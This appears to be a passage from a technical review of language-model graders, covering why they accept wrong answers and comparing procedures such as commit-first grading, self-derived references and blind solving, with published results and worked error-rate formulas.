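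Longer reasoning can make a grader easier to mislead. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared quick verdicts of at most ten tokens with verdicts after extended reasoning. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 96.0 to 85.5 percent when it reasoned at length. Its new errors were concentrated on solutions with plausible steps and a wrong final answer, where it followed the steps instead of checking the result. But the effect depends on the task. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4 to 94.6 percent.

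Anchoring doesn't explain every case in which a model approves a wrong answer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) studied models that check their own answers to questions about medical images. If the earlier answer were the main obstacle, hiding it and asking again should often produce the right one, but doing so corrected only 120 of 1,498 wrong answers, or 8 percent. The model usually made a compatible mistake again, which suggests trouble reading the image. Hiding the candidate answer helps mainly when the grader can solve the problem, as Zhou's could.

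### Leaning towards acceptance

A grader may also accept wrong answers because it tends to accept answers in general. Jain and colleagues call this "agreeableness bias". Their graders approved almost all valid feedback and most of the invalid feedback. This bias can't explain the gap that Sun and colleagues measured, because a pairwise grader has to reject one of the two candidates, but it could matter a great deal in pointwise grading.

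Laddha and colleagues found the same tendency in graders that were given the reference answer. Among their three best graders, about 60 to 65 percent of the errors in quick verdicts were false accepts. If most candidate answers are correct, that share understates the imbalance, because false accepts can come only from the smaller group of wrong answers. These graders didn't need to solve the problems, so failure to solve them can't be the whole reason for the errors.

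Not all graders accept wrong answers more often than they reject correct ones. Oh and colleagues measured both errors on questions that the graders had answered correctly themselves. PaLM-2 accepted 84 percent of the wrong answers and rejected 9 percent of the correct ones, while GPT-4 accepted 20 percent of the wrong answers and rejected 21 percent of the correct ones.

A grader's bias toward accepting answers can also depend on what it reads. When Opus 4.5 saw only the proposer's answer to an ARC puzzle, 43 percent of its errors were false accepts and the rest were rejections of correct answers. When the proposer also argued for its answer, the share of false accepts rose to 92 percent. For Gemini 3 Flash, it rose from 55 to 96 percent. About 40 percent of the answers that Opus 4.5 judged were wrong, so the argument raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from roughly 40 to 70 percent.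 Its total errors still fell, from 37.0 to 30.3 percent of verdicts, because it rejected far fewer correct answers. At least for these two graders, much of the bias came from the proposer's argument and not from a fixed tendency to accept.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that graders accept more wrong answers from models whose solutions resemble their own. The graders may favour familiar reasoning, or they may make the same mistakes as those models. If they make the same mistakes, a grader's own answer will match the wrong one even when the grader solves the problem independently.

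### When should the grader's own answer help?

These explanations predict that a grader's own answer will improve its verdict only under two conditions. The grader must reach its answer without being influenced by the candidate answer, since otherwise comparing the two just confirms the candidate. It must also base its verdict on the comparison, because small graders can misjudge a pair even with the true answer in the prompt.

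Telling a grader to "solve the problem first" doesn't guarantee that it will reach its own answer independently or stick to that answer when it grades. Zhou's grader had such an instruction and still accepted most of the wrong answers. Making the grader commit to an answer before it uses the candidate answer, or hiding the candidate answer until then, should better preserve its independence. Having a program compare the two final answers should prevent the grader from overruling its own result. These measures should help most with wrong answers to problems that the grader solves reliably, and little where the grader would make the same mistake itself.

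## How is a grader made to work out its own answer first?

Developers can tell the grader in its grading instructions to solve the problem, or they can have it solve the problem before it sees the candidate answer. Both methods date from 2023.

### Origins

The starting point was a simple arithmetic failure reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Asked for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, GPT-4 correctly answered $280. But when it graded two wrong answers to the same question, $115 and $295, it listed the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, added them up to $295, and judged the second answer correct.

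The researchers then compared three prompts on ten mathematics questions, using answers from two weak models. GPT-4 judged every pair in both orders, which gave 20 verdicts per prompt. A verdict counted as a failure if GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct. GPT-4 failed 14 times with the default prompt, which asked for a comparison and a short explanation, and 6 times when told to solve the question independently before grading. For the third prompt, GPT-4 first answered the question in a separate request, and the researchers pasted its answer into the grading prompt as a reference. It then failed 3 times. Twenty verdicts on ten questions are too few to show that pasting in a reference works better than telling GPT-4 to solve the question first, but both did far better than the default.

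Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, tried pasting the grader's own answer into its prompt as a reference for tasks outside mathematics. Their collection, LLMBar, contains 419 pairs of outputs, with only one output in each pair following the user's instruction. In 319 of the pairs, the researchers chose the worse output to be misleading. In one example, the user wants to know what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The better output mentions only an independence referendum, while the other describes the region's culture and politics at length without answering. A grader that has already answered the question can detect that the longer output leaves out the referendum.

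On the misleading pairs, the reference raised GPT-4's accuracy slightly, from 80.8 to 82.6 percent. Asking GPT-4 to explain its reasoning about the candidates before choosing, instead of answering the question first, lowered accuracy to 76.6 percent, because GPT-4 often favoured the more polished output in its explanations.

Standard tools soon included solve-first instructions. According to *JudgeBench* (2024), the grading prompt for Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat questions, has the grader write its own reference answer before it analyses the two candidate answers.

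### Four procedures and one problem

The procedures differ in how well they keep the candidate answer from influencing the grader's own solution, and in how many *calls*, or requests to a model, they use. The model receives only the text in the current call, so nothing carries over from an earlier call unless the software includes it.

| Procedure | In view while the grader solves | What decides the verdict | Calls for one candidate | Calls for 64 candidates to one question |
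|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving while grading | Question and candidate | The grader | 1 | 64 |
| Commit-first grading | Question and candidate | The grader, or a program that compares the two answers | 1 | 64 |
| Self-derived reference | Question only | The grader, with its earlier answer in the prompt | 2 | 65 |
| Blind solving | Question only | A program that compares the two answers | 1 | 1 |

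The graph problem from Sun and colleagues shows how these differences matter. The point (4, 7) on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1 corresponds to the point (8, 2) on y = f(x), so the correct coordinate sum is 10. The wrong candidate solution halves the x-coordinate instead of doubling it, which gives a sum of 4. The outcomes below are illustrative.

### Solving while grading

The grader receives the question, the candidate answer and an instruction such as "Check whether this answer is right. Solve the problem yourself as you go, then reply CORRECT or INCORRECT." It writes its working and its verdict in one reply, and the candidate answer passes if the verdict is CORRECT.

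On the graph problem, the grader might start correctly with f(8) = 2, then copy the candidate's step of halving the 4. It would get (2, 2), add the coordinates to get 4, and accept the candidate's answer because it is also 4.

Each token a language model writes depends on all the text before it. The candidate is part of that text from the start, so anything in it, including its method, intermediate steps and final answer, can influence the grader's solution.

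Zheng and colleagues give an example from their solve-first prompt. The question was how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The answer is 19, the integers from −14 to 4. One candidate found the right range but counted 20 integers in it. GPT-4 copied this working, including the miscount, and marked down the other candidate, which had the correct answer. When GPT-4 solved the problem separately, it got 19.

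Their prompt told GPT-4 to solve the question first, but didn't require it to state its own final answer before turning to the candidates. The software therefore couldn't check whether GPT-4 had reached one.

### Commit-first grading

Commit-first grading also takes one call and uses the same inputs, but the prompt fixes the order of the reply. An example prompt is "Solve the problem and write your result after 'My answer:'. Only then compare the candidate with your result and give a verdict." Sun and colleagues use a similar prompt, which requires the grader to put its final answer in a box before it evaluates two candidates.

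The grader commits to its own answer before giving a verdict so that the answer can influence the verdict, which depends on the text before it. A solution written after the verdict can only justify it. The fixed format also lets software discard any reply that lacks a committed answer.

The grader can decide whether to accept the candidate's answer, or a program can compare the grader's committed answer with the candidate's final answer and ignore the grader's verdict. The second method prevents a grader that has committed to an answer of 10 from then accepting a candidate's answer of 4.

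On the graph problem, the grader works out f(8) = 2, writes "My answer: 10", compares this with the candidate's 4, and rejects the candidate's answer. A real transcript from Sun and colleagues shows the same steps, though they had trained that grader, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, to solve the problem before judging.

The candidates can still influence the committed answer. In the prompt that Sun and colleagues use, the instruction to solve comes before the candidates, but the model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. It might therefore repeat a candidate's error, such as halving the 4, and commit to the wrong answer. Developers can measure this influence by having the same grader solve the same problems without seeing the candidates. If its committed answers match wrong candidates more often than the answers it gives without seeing them, the candidates are influencing it.

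In practice the leak can be small: commitment removed nearly all of the false accepts by the grader that Zhou tested.

### A self-derived reference in a separate call

Hiding the candidate answer while the grader solves the question requires two calls. The first contains only the question and an instruction to solve it. The second contains the question, the candidate answer and the grader's own answer from the first call, with an instruction such as "Compare the candidate with this reference answer and decide whether it is correct," and the grader's verdict becomes the grade.

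On the graph problem, the first call returns 10. In the second call, the grader receives 10 as the reference and 4 as the candidate answer, and it rejects the candidate.

Although the candidate can't influence the reference, it can still influence the verdict. The grader might accept the halving step, judge that the reference contains a mistake, and mark 4 as correct. This risk is greater for weak graders, since some misjudge pairs even when the prompt includes the true answer.

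The wording of the second prompt affects how much weight the grader gives the reference. Zeng and colleagues described the reference in the prompt as the output of "a strong AI assistant", although the grader had produced it. The stated source of an answer influences graders, so this label may make the grader less likely to overrule a correct reference but also less likely to detect a wrong one.

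In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) paste in the grader's earlier answer but also tell the grader to solve the problem again and compare its new result with both the reference and the candidate. The second solution might catch a mistake in the first, but the candidate could influence it because the grader can now see the candidate while solving. If the grader gets 4 this time, it has two answers of 4 and a reference of 10.

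Developers should also remove any earlier scores from the second prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that random scores presented as genuine earlier evaluations shifted the verdicts of seven of the eight graders tested, although the size of the effect varied widely and the test covered only 20 answers.

The extra call adds relatively little compute when a question has many candidate answers, because the grader can reuse one reference for all of them. Lin and colleagues graded answers from three models to each question, so each grader needed only one reference per question.

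### Blind solving and an automatic match

In blind solving, the model receives the question without the candidate, along with an instruction such as "Solve this problem and put your final answer in a box." A program then extracts the final answer from the candidate, compares it with the model's answer, and accepts the candidate if they match.

On the graph problem, the model answers 10, the program finds 4 in the candidate, and the candidate fails. The candidate's explanation makes no difference because no model reads it. The program can still falsely accept the candidate if the model also halves the 4 and gets 4.

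The question itself can also contain a hint. If a user writes "I think the answer is 4, am I right?", the model still receives a suggested answer even though the candidate answer is hidden. The software can remove such a remark before the model solves the problem.

The example grader from the first section shows the drawback of accepting only exact matches. With blind solving and perfect matching, it would accept at most 4 of the 10 wrong candidates instead of 8, because it can solve the other 6 problems. But it would also reject 12 of the 90 correct candidates instead of 2, because it can't solve those 12 problems. Its overall accuracy would fall from 90 percent to between 84 and 88 percent, even though it would catch at least three times as many wrong answers.

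Blind solving also ignores the candidate's reasoning, so a candidate that reaches 10 through two mistakes that cancel out will pass. This is acceptable if only the result matters, but not if the grader is marking a student's working. The method also needs a final answer that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for essays or stories.

### Matching answers that look different

A program that compared raw text would treat "10", "10.0" and "the sum is 10" as three different answers. Developers can reduce this problem by asking for the final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and converting it to a standard form. The program can remove units and formatting, turn fractions into decimals, and use algebra software to check whether two expressions are equal. Some equivalences depend on the question. For the price that falls by 20 percent and then rises by 20 percent, "4 percent lower" and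 "96 percent of the original" are both right.

The program rejects correct candidates if its matching is too strict and accepts wrong ones if it is too loose. For example, a program that looked for "10" anywhere in the candidate would accept a solution that mentions 10 in an intermediate step but gives 4 as its final answer.

When the answers are full sentences, a model can do the matching. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) tested this step without asking the graders to solve the questions themselves. Three graders received the question, the candidate answer and a reference answer from the dataset, and the majority verdict counted. On 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, human annotators accepted 55 of one model's answers and the graders accepted 48. On HotpotQA, where answers are usually shorter, the figures were 96 and 95. A model can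 therefore make matching errors even when the reference is right, particularly on questions that need more interpretation.

A matching model also brings back some of the risk that blind solving avoids, because it reads part of the candidate. Showing it only the two final answers, without the candidate's reasoning, keeps that risk small.

### Taking several attempts and abstaining

A single attempt at a problem can go wrong by chance, so the grader can solve the problem several times and the software can use the most common answer as the reference. If the grader gets a problem right 80 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least three of five attempts are right is about 94 percent.

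Voting makes a grader less accurate when it usually makes the same mistake. If it gives one wrong answer 70 percent of the time and the right answer 30 percent of the time, the right answer wins a vote among five attempts only about 16 percent of the time.

The system can also abstain when the attempts disagree, and then send the candidate to a person or leave it out of training. In the example with 80 percent accuracy, if the system requires four of the five attempts to agree, it will abstain about 26 percent of the time, and the chance of using a wrong reference will fall from as much as 6 percent to less than 1 percent. Abstention doesn't help when the grader makes the same mistake every time, because the attempts will all agree.

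Voting on verdicts, which *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* calls "N-best", doesn't help when the candidate answer misleads the grader every time. Voting on solutions avoids this problem because the grader produces them without seeing the candidate. It also takes less compute when there are many candidates, since five attempts at one question can be used to grade all of them.

Either kind of vote needs attempts that vary. Badshah and Sajjad had each of their graders judge the same answers five times with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) set to zero. The explanations changed from run to run, but the verdicts were consistent, so a vote among them would have added almost nothing.

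### Using another solver or running code

A different model can supply the reference answer, which is useful when the grader is too weak to solve the problem. Zeng and colleagues tested Prometheus, a grader with 13 billion parameters that scores outputs from 1 to 5. Without a reference answer, it judged fewer than half of the pairs correctly in the two largest groups of misleading examples. With reference answers from GPT-4, it scored clearly above chance on the misleading pairs overall.

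When the same model writes and grades the candidates, its blind answer may repeat a candidate's mistake. Using a solver from a different model family can also help here because it may make different mistakes, though many models make the same mistake on some problems.

For arithmetic, the solver can write and run a short program instead of doing the calculation in text. This would have prevented GPT-4's mistake with the book prices, where it added 100, 90 and 90 incorrectly.

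Comparing text doesn't work for programming tasks, because two correct programs rarely have the same text. Instead, the software can run the candidate and the grader's own program on the same inputs and compare the outputs. This checks only the chosen inputs, so it misses a failure on zero if zero isn't one of them. But reading the code without running it can be much less reliable. When Zhou had a small Qwen3 model judge its own solutions to problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the model accepted 44.5 percent of the wrong ones.

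### Comparing two candidates

A grader that has its own answer can still favour a candidate because of its position, so swapping the candidates' order is still useful. Zheng and colleagues declare a winner only if the same candidate wins in both orders, and otherwise a tie. For large evaluations, they suggest assigning the order at random, which takes less compute and lets the bias average out.

Zeng and colleagues add a third call when the two verdicts conflict, in which the grader reads its two earlier explanations and makes a final choice. On the misleading pairs, this raised the share of GPT-4's verdicts that stayed the same after a swap from 87.6 to 96.0 percent, though a grader can make the same wrong choice in both orders. Accuracy rose from 76.6 to 80.1 percent, which was still no better than the 80.8 percent GPT-4 achieved by choosing without an explanation.

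Blind solving makes swapping unnecessary because the program checks each candidate separately. If only one candidate matches the grader's answer, that candidate wins. If both match or neither does, they tie, and developers need another criterion to choose between them.

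## How much does a grader's own answer improve its verdicts?

Lin and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of grading with and without the grader's own answer as a reference. They had 11 graders judge answers on 21 subtasks, with 100 questions in each. Three weaker models (Ministral 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B) answered every question, so each grader had 300 answers to judge per subtask. Fourteen subtasks were subject areas of MMLU-Pro, and three were GSM8K and two harder variants of it. The other four came from Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, where people had chosen between two chatbot replies.

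Each grader judged the candidates with two prompts. The ordinary step-by-step prompt contained the question and the candidate, and the other also contained the grader's earlier answer as a reference. Both included an instruction to solve the question before giving a verdict. The study therefore measures how much the earlier answer helps a grader that is already instructed to solve the question while grading. The gain over a grader that never tries to solve it could be larger.

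### Too many "correct" verdicts

With the ordinary prompt, the graders called too many candidates correct. On MMLU-Pro, the share they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was really correct. This excess follows from the two error rates:

excess = false-accept rate × share of wrong candidates − false-reject rate × share of correct candidates

If half the candidates are wrong, an excess of 20 points means that the grader accepts at least 40 percent of the wrong ones. The excess can't be larger than the share of wrong candidates. On GSM8K, where the problems were easier and most answers were right, it was only 1 to 7 points, which doesn't show that the graders were more careful there. Only Gemma 3 4B had a negative excess on any set, accepting slightly too few candidates on a variant of GSM8K.

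Because graders lean towards acceptance, some of the results are easy to misread as showing that knowing the answer makes a model a much better grader. Lin and colleagues score verdicts by F1, which combines the share of accepted candidates that are correct with the share of correct candidates that the grader accepts. On MMLU-Pro, the graders' F1 was 86 to 91 percent on questions they had answered correctly and 33 to 55 percent on the rest.

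But a program that accepts every candidate would show a similar drop. Its F1 is 89 percent when 80 percent of the candidates are correct, and 33 percent when 20 percent are. Questions that a grader can answer tend to be easy for other models too, so more of the candidates are correct. Lin and colleagues recognised this problem and looked for a measure that accounts for whether the candidate is correct.

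### Do graders judge well where they solve well?

Their measure is a *partial correlation*. For each verdict they recorded whether the grader had solved the question itself (G), whether its verdict was right (J) and whether the candidate was correct (A). An ordinary correlation between G and J runs from −1 to 1, and it is high if the grader's right verdicts fall mainly on the questions it can solve. The partial correlation removes the part of this link that the candidate's correctness accounts for:

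r(G,J given A) = (r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)) ÷ √((1 − r(G,A)²) × (1 − r(J,A)²))

Here r(G,J) is the ordinary correlation between G and J, and likewise for the other pairs.

The main results cover 11 graders on three sets of questions, or 33 cases. With the ordinary prompt, the partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 cases and above 0.5 in none. With the grader's own answer in the prompt, it was above 0.5 in 22 cases and below 0.3 in one. The correlation rose by about 0.35 on average.

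The rise shows that the graders used the reference. It also suggests that their verdicts had previously depended little on their own ability to solve the question, even though the prompt had told them to solve it first. But it doesn't show that the verdicts became more accurate, because a grader that compares candidate answers with its own will almost inevitably judge well where it solves well.

A grader can have a high partial correlation and still give inaccurate verdicts, as an invented example shows. Suppose 60 of 100 candidates are correct. A grader solves the problems for 30 of the correct candidates and 10 of the wrong ones, and a program accepts a candidate only if it matches the grader's answer. The program accepts 30 correct candidates and rejects the other 30. It also rejects the 10 wrong candidates whose problems the grader solved. Suppose it rejects 20 of the other 30 wrong candidates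 too, because two wrong answers often differ. The partial correlation is 0.78, higher than any grader in the study reached on MMLU-Pro. Yet only 60 of the 100 verdicts are right, the same number as if the program had accepted every candidate. Conversely, a grader whose verdicts were right 95 percent of the time would have a partial correlation of zero if its errors were unrelated to which problems it could solve.

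Mistral Medium 3 is a real example from the study. It solved every problem in one variant of GSM8K, which makes it an ideal source of references. The study reports its partial correlation on that variant as zero with both prompts, because there were no unsolved problems to compare with the solved ones.

The highest correlations also come from an unusual task. Ten of the 22 cases above 0.5 are on the writing questions from MT-Bench, where Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.93. In this task, the grader judged another model's verdict (A, B or tie) on which of two replies was better, and its own answer was its earlier verdict on the same pair. A grader that sticks to its earlier verdict will get a high correlation, whether or not people agree with that verdict.

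### The effect on the verdicts themselves

On MMLU-Pro, using their own answers as a reference gave graders a higher F1 than the ordinary prompt only if they could answer more than about half of the questions correctly. Weaker graders did worse when they saw their own answers. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ between datasets, and results from 11 graders on one benchmark are too few to locate it precisely.

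Their error analysis shows why there is a threshold. The gain comes from wrong candidates on questions the grader can answer, which are also the cases where a solve-to-judge gap does the most harm. F1 for spotting these wrong answers ranged from 0.46 to 0.75 with the ordinary prompt and from 0.78 to 0.97 with the reference. Because every candidate in this group is wrong, those scores correspond to catching 30 to 60 percent of them with the ordinary prompt and 64 to 94 percent with the reference. The loss comes from questions the grader had answered incorrectly, because it then compared candidates with a wrong answer.

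### No reference, the grader's own and a human's

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested graders with their own answer as the reference, with no reference, and with a reference written or corrected by people. They created BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions in 80 two-part conversations, with reference answers by domain experts, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three analysts marked each of the 1,200 responses. The researchers dropped the 13 percent of responses on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

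GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's 40 reference answers, and 15 were wrong or inconsistent, so the benchmark had to be corrected first. One answer gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of a lost minus sign. Anyone who used GPT-4 as a grader with the original references was in effect giving it its own answers.

Five of the models then served as graders, and the majority of five attempts decided each verdict. Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with the analysts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two markers would reach by chance:

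kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The example grader from the first section, which was right 90 percent of the time but accepted 8 of 10 wrong candidates, has a kappa of only 0.24.

The next table gives kappa for pairwise grading, where one response in each pair was correct and the other wrong. It separates questions the grader had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

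| Grader | Answered correctly: no reference | Own | Human | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

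On questions the grader could answer, its own answer raised agreement for all five graders, by 0.04 to 0.22. On the other questions, it raised agreement for none of them, while a human reference made a large difference. Some of the individual changes are within the margin of error, but the pattern is the same in every row. It also fits what Lin and colleagues found with different graders and questions.

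Even on questions a grader had answered correctly, grading with its own answer worked less well than grading with the human reference. The gap was small for Phi-4 (0.88 against 0.91) and large for Yi (0.53 against 0.77). One possible reason is that the analysts marked the whole response, so a response with a correct final answer but a faulty step counted as wrong, and an expert's worked solution may have made such steps easier to spot.

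### An improvement that depends on the measure

The pointwise results are harder to interpret. Phi-4's overall kappa rose from 0.27 with no reference to 0.47 with its own answer as the reference. Yet kappa barely changed on the questions Phi-4 could answer (0.48 to 0.47) or on those it couldn't (0.03 to 0.02).

Both results can be true because the two groups of questions differ in how many candidates are correct. When Phi-4 saw its own wrong answer, it probably rejected most candidates. Those questions were probably hard for other models too, so most of the rejected candidates were wrong. Overall agreement therefore went up, even though Phi-4 became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones within that group. A pairwise grader has to pick one response from each pair, so it can't improve its score by rejecting most candidates. This makes the pairwise table the better guide to whether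 a reference helps a grader tell right answers from wrong ones.

In pointwise grading, a self-derived reference left overall F1 unchanged for two graders and lowered it for three, although kappa rose for four of the five. This would be expected if the graders became stricter. They caught more wrong candidates but also rejected correct ones, and F1 doesn't directly count correct rejections. The threshold Lin and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro is also based on F1, so it might be lower for a developer who cares mostly about false accepts.

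### How fair was the comparison?

The experiment's design favours the human reference. The analysts had the same reference when they marked the responses, and their guidelines required them to grade as if it were right. A grader with that reference repeats their procedure, so some of its agreement with theirs would remain even if the reference contained a mistake.

The second detail is that the prompts described the reference as "always correct". This was reasonable for the human references but not for the grader's own answers. A grader that follows such a prompt can't discard its own answer when a candidate answer exposes a mistake in it, which may have increased the losses on questions it had got wrong. GPT-4o did sometimes overrule a reference that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. It might have done so more often if the prompt had described the reference as the grader's own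 attempt, but the experiment didn't include such a prompt.

When Krumdick and colleagues limited the GPT-4o references to answers that people had checked and found correct, human references lost most of their advantage. Correctness seems to matter much more than who wrote the reference. This is encouraging for using a grader's own answers as references on problems it solves reliably. It also explains why a weak grader with a good reference can beat a strong grader without one. In pointwise grading, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references reached a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o with its own answers.

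With every type of reference, graders were more likely to accept their own wrong responses than wrong responses from other models. The difference was especially large when the grader had also written the reference, probably because the model's wrong response and its wrong reference contain the same mistake. A self-derived reference is therefore likely to increase this bias when developers use one model to both write and grade answers.

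### Newer graders with a correct reference

The graders in both studies are now old. Lin and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral models from 2024 and the first half of 2025. The graders in *No Free Labels* all date from 2024. More recent experiments test current graders but give them a correct answer or another model's answer. These experiments show how much a grader could gain if its own answer were always right.

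Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested graders in three languages. They first checked each grader's knowledge of the task it would judge, then varied whether the prompt contained a reference answer and where it appeared. Without a reference, the graders gave too much credit to wrong answers. Adding one flipped up to 85 percent of verdicts in some settings. This was the largest change they found and doesn't show the typical effect, but when they compared a subset with human labels, the flips were generally in the right direction. They recommend that developers grade a sample with references before trusting a grader without them.

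In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) measured the exact error rates of a strong current grader on questions about solar-cell research. They used a database of 45,441 devices to compute the answers to 755 questions, such as what the median efficiency of a certain kind of cell is. Six systems built on Qwen3-14B produced 4,530 candidate answers, of which 20.4 percent were correct. The table shows the effect of giving the grader the computed answer.

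| Grader | False-accept rate, no reference | With correct answer | False-reject rate, no reference | With correct answer | Kappa, no reference | With correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.1% | 0.1% | 30.7% | 2.3% | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.7% | 10.3% | 41.1% | 16.6% | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.0% | 17.0% | 22.4% | 7.3% | 0.11 | 0.62 |

Even one of the stronger current models rejected nearly a third of the correct answers when it had nothing to compare them with. Giving it eight passages from the relevant papers hardly helped (kappa 0.58), because that is too few to determine a median over hundreds of devices.

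A self-derived reference would not have closed this gap, at least for Qwen3-14B. The model would produce its reference by answering from memory. One of the six systems was Qwen3-14B answering this way, and it was right only 4.2 percent of the time. When Qwen3-14B graded without a reference, it ranked this system first of the six and accepted 67.9 percent of its wrong answers.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a correct reference raised a grader's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919 on 500 pairs, but notes that part of this gain is mechanical because a correct candidate simply repeats the reference. When a correct answer can take a different form, matching it against the reference causes false rejects. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), grading against references produced 5 wrongly lenient verdicts and 66 wrongly strict ones on 624 answers,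 mostly because the references were incomplete. A short answer that a grader writes for itself could be incomplete in the same way.

### Does reasoning already do the same job?

Many current graders write long reasoning before giving a verdict, and may work out the answer as they go. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) provides some evidence of how much this reasoning helps. On JudgeBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is correct, GPT-5.6 chose correctly 84.4 percent of the time when it gave only a verdict and 93.1 percent when it reasoned first. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, improved from 65.6 to 84.0 percent.

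Subramanian mainly tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for a question about a text in a single step and can't write out a solution. GPT-5.6 wrote one short reference per question, and the decision models were asked whether each response agreed with it. Jev, one of the best known, rose from 82.3 to 91.4 percent on JudgeBench, and the much smaller Kev-4B rose from 66.6 to 88.0. Given a good answer, these models came close to graders that reason at length, which suggests that much of the benefit of reasoning on such questions comes from having the solution.

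This leaves open how much a grader like GPT-5.6 with reasoning would gain from seeing an answer it had worked out in a separate call. If it already reaches the right answer while judging, adding that answer to the prompt is redundant. If the candidate response sometimes misleads it, as happened to the weaker graders in earlier experiments, the separate answer could still help. None of the newer studies compares such a grader's verdicts with and without the separate answer.

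### Does an own answer protect against irrelevant features?

Better verdicts overall don't show that a grader has become less sensitive to length, tone or a stated source. Working out its own answer first might correct calculation errors but leave the grader just as easily swayed by a polished answer.

Subramanian measured how much style affects graders that have no reference. On RM-Bench, where right and wrong answers vary in style, Jev was 12.9 points less accurate when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. The drop was 15.0 to 33.1 points for the other decision models and 11.3 points for GPT-5.6 without reasoning.

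The gains on JudgeBench don't show whether a reference weakens this effect, because they cover errors of every kind. Also, GPT-5.6 wrote the references, so none of the decision models used its own answer. The task changed too, since the models chose the better of two responses without a reference, but with one they checked whether a single response had the same final answer. Asking only about the final answer might by itself reduce the influence of style.

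The solar-cell study hints that a correct reference might help. Without a reference, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6 percent of the wrong answers from a system that queried a database, but only 6 to 11 percent of those from systems that searched text. With the correct answer in the prompt, it accepted 0.8 percent of the wrong database answers. The database answers may have been convincing because their style was precise or because their errors were subtler, but Han and colleagues didn't vary style separately from content.

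Two earlier experiments had graders use their own answers to judge misleading candidates. GPT-4 gained little on the misleading pairs in LLMBar, which test instructions where a response can fail in many ways. Zhou's grader rejected almost every wrong answer once it had to commit to its own first, but on arithmetic that it could nearly always do. Neither experiment changed one irrelevant feature while keeping the rest of the candidate fixed, so neither shows which features lost their influence on the verdict.

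No study described here directly tests whether a grader's own answer protects it from being swayed by padding or false claims of authority, although the test would be simple. Researchers would take problems that a grader solves reliably, add padding or a false claim of authority to the wrong candidate answers, and count how many verdicts change, first without the grader's own answer in the prompt and then with it. If the answer protects the grader, fewer verdicts should change the second time. A third run with unrelated text in place of the answer, like the random references that Krumdick and colleagues used, would show whether the protection comes from the answer or just from the extra text.

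## What happens when the grader's own answer is wrong?

When a grader compares candidates with its own answer, that answer will sometimes be wrong. The harm depends on how often the grader is wrong and how often its mistakes match the candidate's. Blind solving is the easiest procedure to analyse, because a program compares the two final answers and the grader cannot overrule the result.

### The error rates of blind solving

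Let s be the grader's solve accuracy. Let c be the chance that, when the grader and the candidate are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer. A correct candidate passes only if the grader also finds the right answer. A wrong candidate passes only if the grader makes a mistake and arrives at the same wrong answer. So:

share of correct candidates accepted = s

share of wrong candidates accepted = (1 − s) × c

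The false-reject rate is therefore 1 − s, and the false-accept rate is (1 − s) × c. Since c is at most 1, the false-accept rate is at most 1 − s. Zhou compared this limit with measured rates to detect anchoring.

The formulas assume that the candidate doesn't influence the grader's solution and that the program matches answers perfectly, but matching is often far from perfect. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested math-verify, a widely used matching program, on 2,000 answers, half of them correct. Its verdicts were right for 85.6 percent of numerical answers, 75.6 percent of algebraic expressions and 51.6 percent of answers in words, where guessing would get 50 percent. Matching that is too loose can push the false-accept rate above 1 − s.

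The formulas also use one value of s for every problem, but graders tend to fail on the same hard problems as the models they grade. The limit on false accepts therefore depends on s for the problems that candidates get wrong. For the example grader from the first section, that value is 60 percent, compared with 84 percent across all problems.

### The break-even point

An invented case shows when blind solving is worth using. Suppose 600 of 1,000 candidates are correct and 400 are wrong, and c is 0.3. The overall share of right verdicts is then:

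0.6 × s + 0.4 × (1 − 0.3 × (1 − s)) = 0.28 + 0.72 × s

The alternative is a reference-free grader that accepts 95 percent of the correct candidates and 50 percent of the wrong ones.

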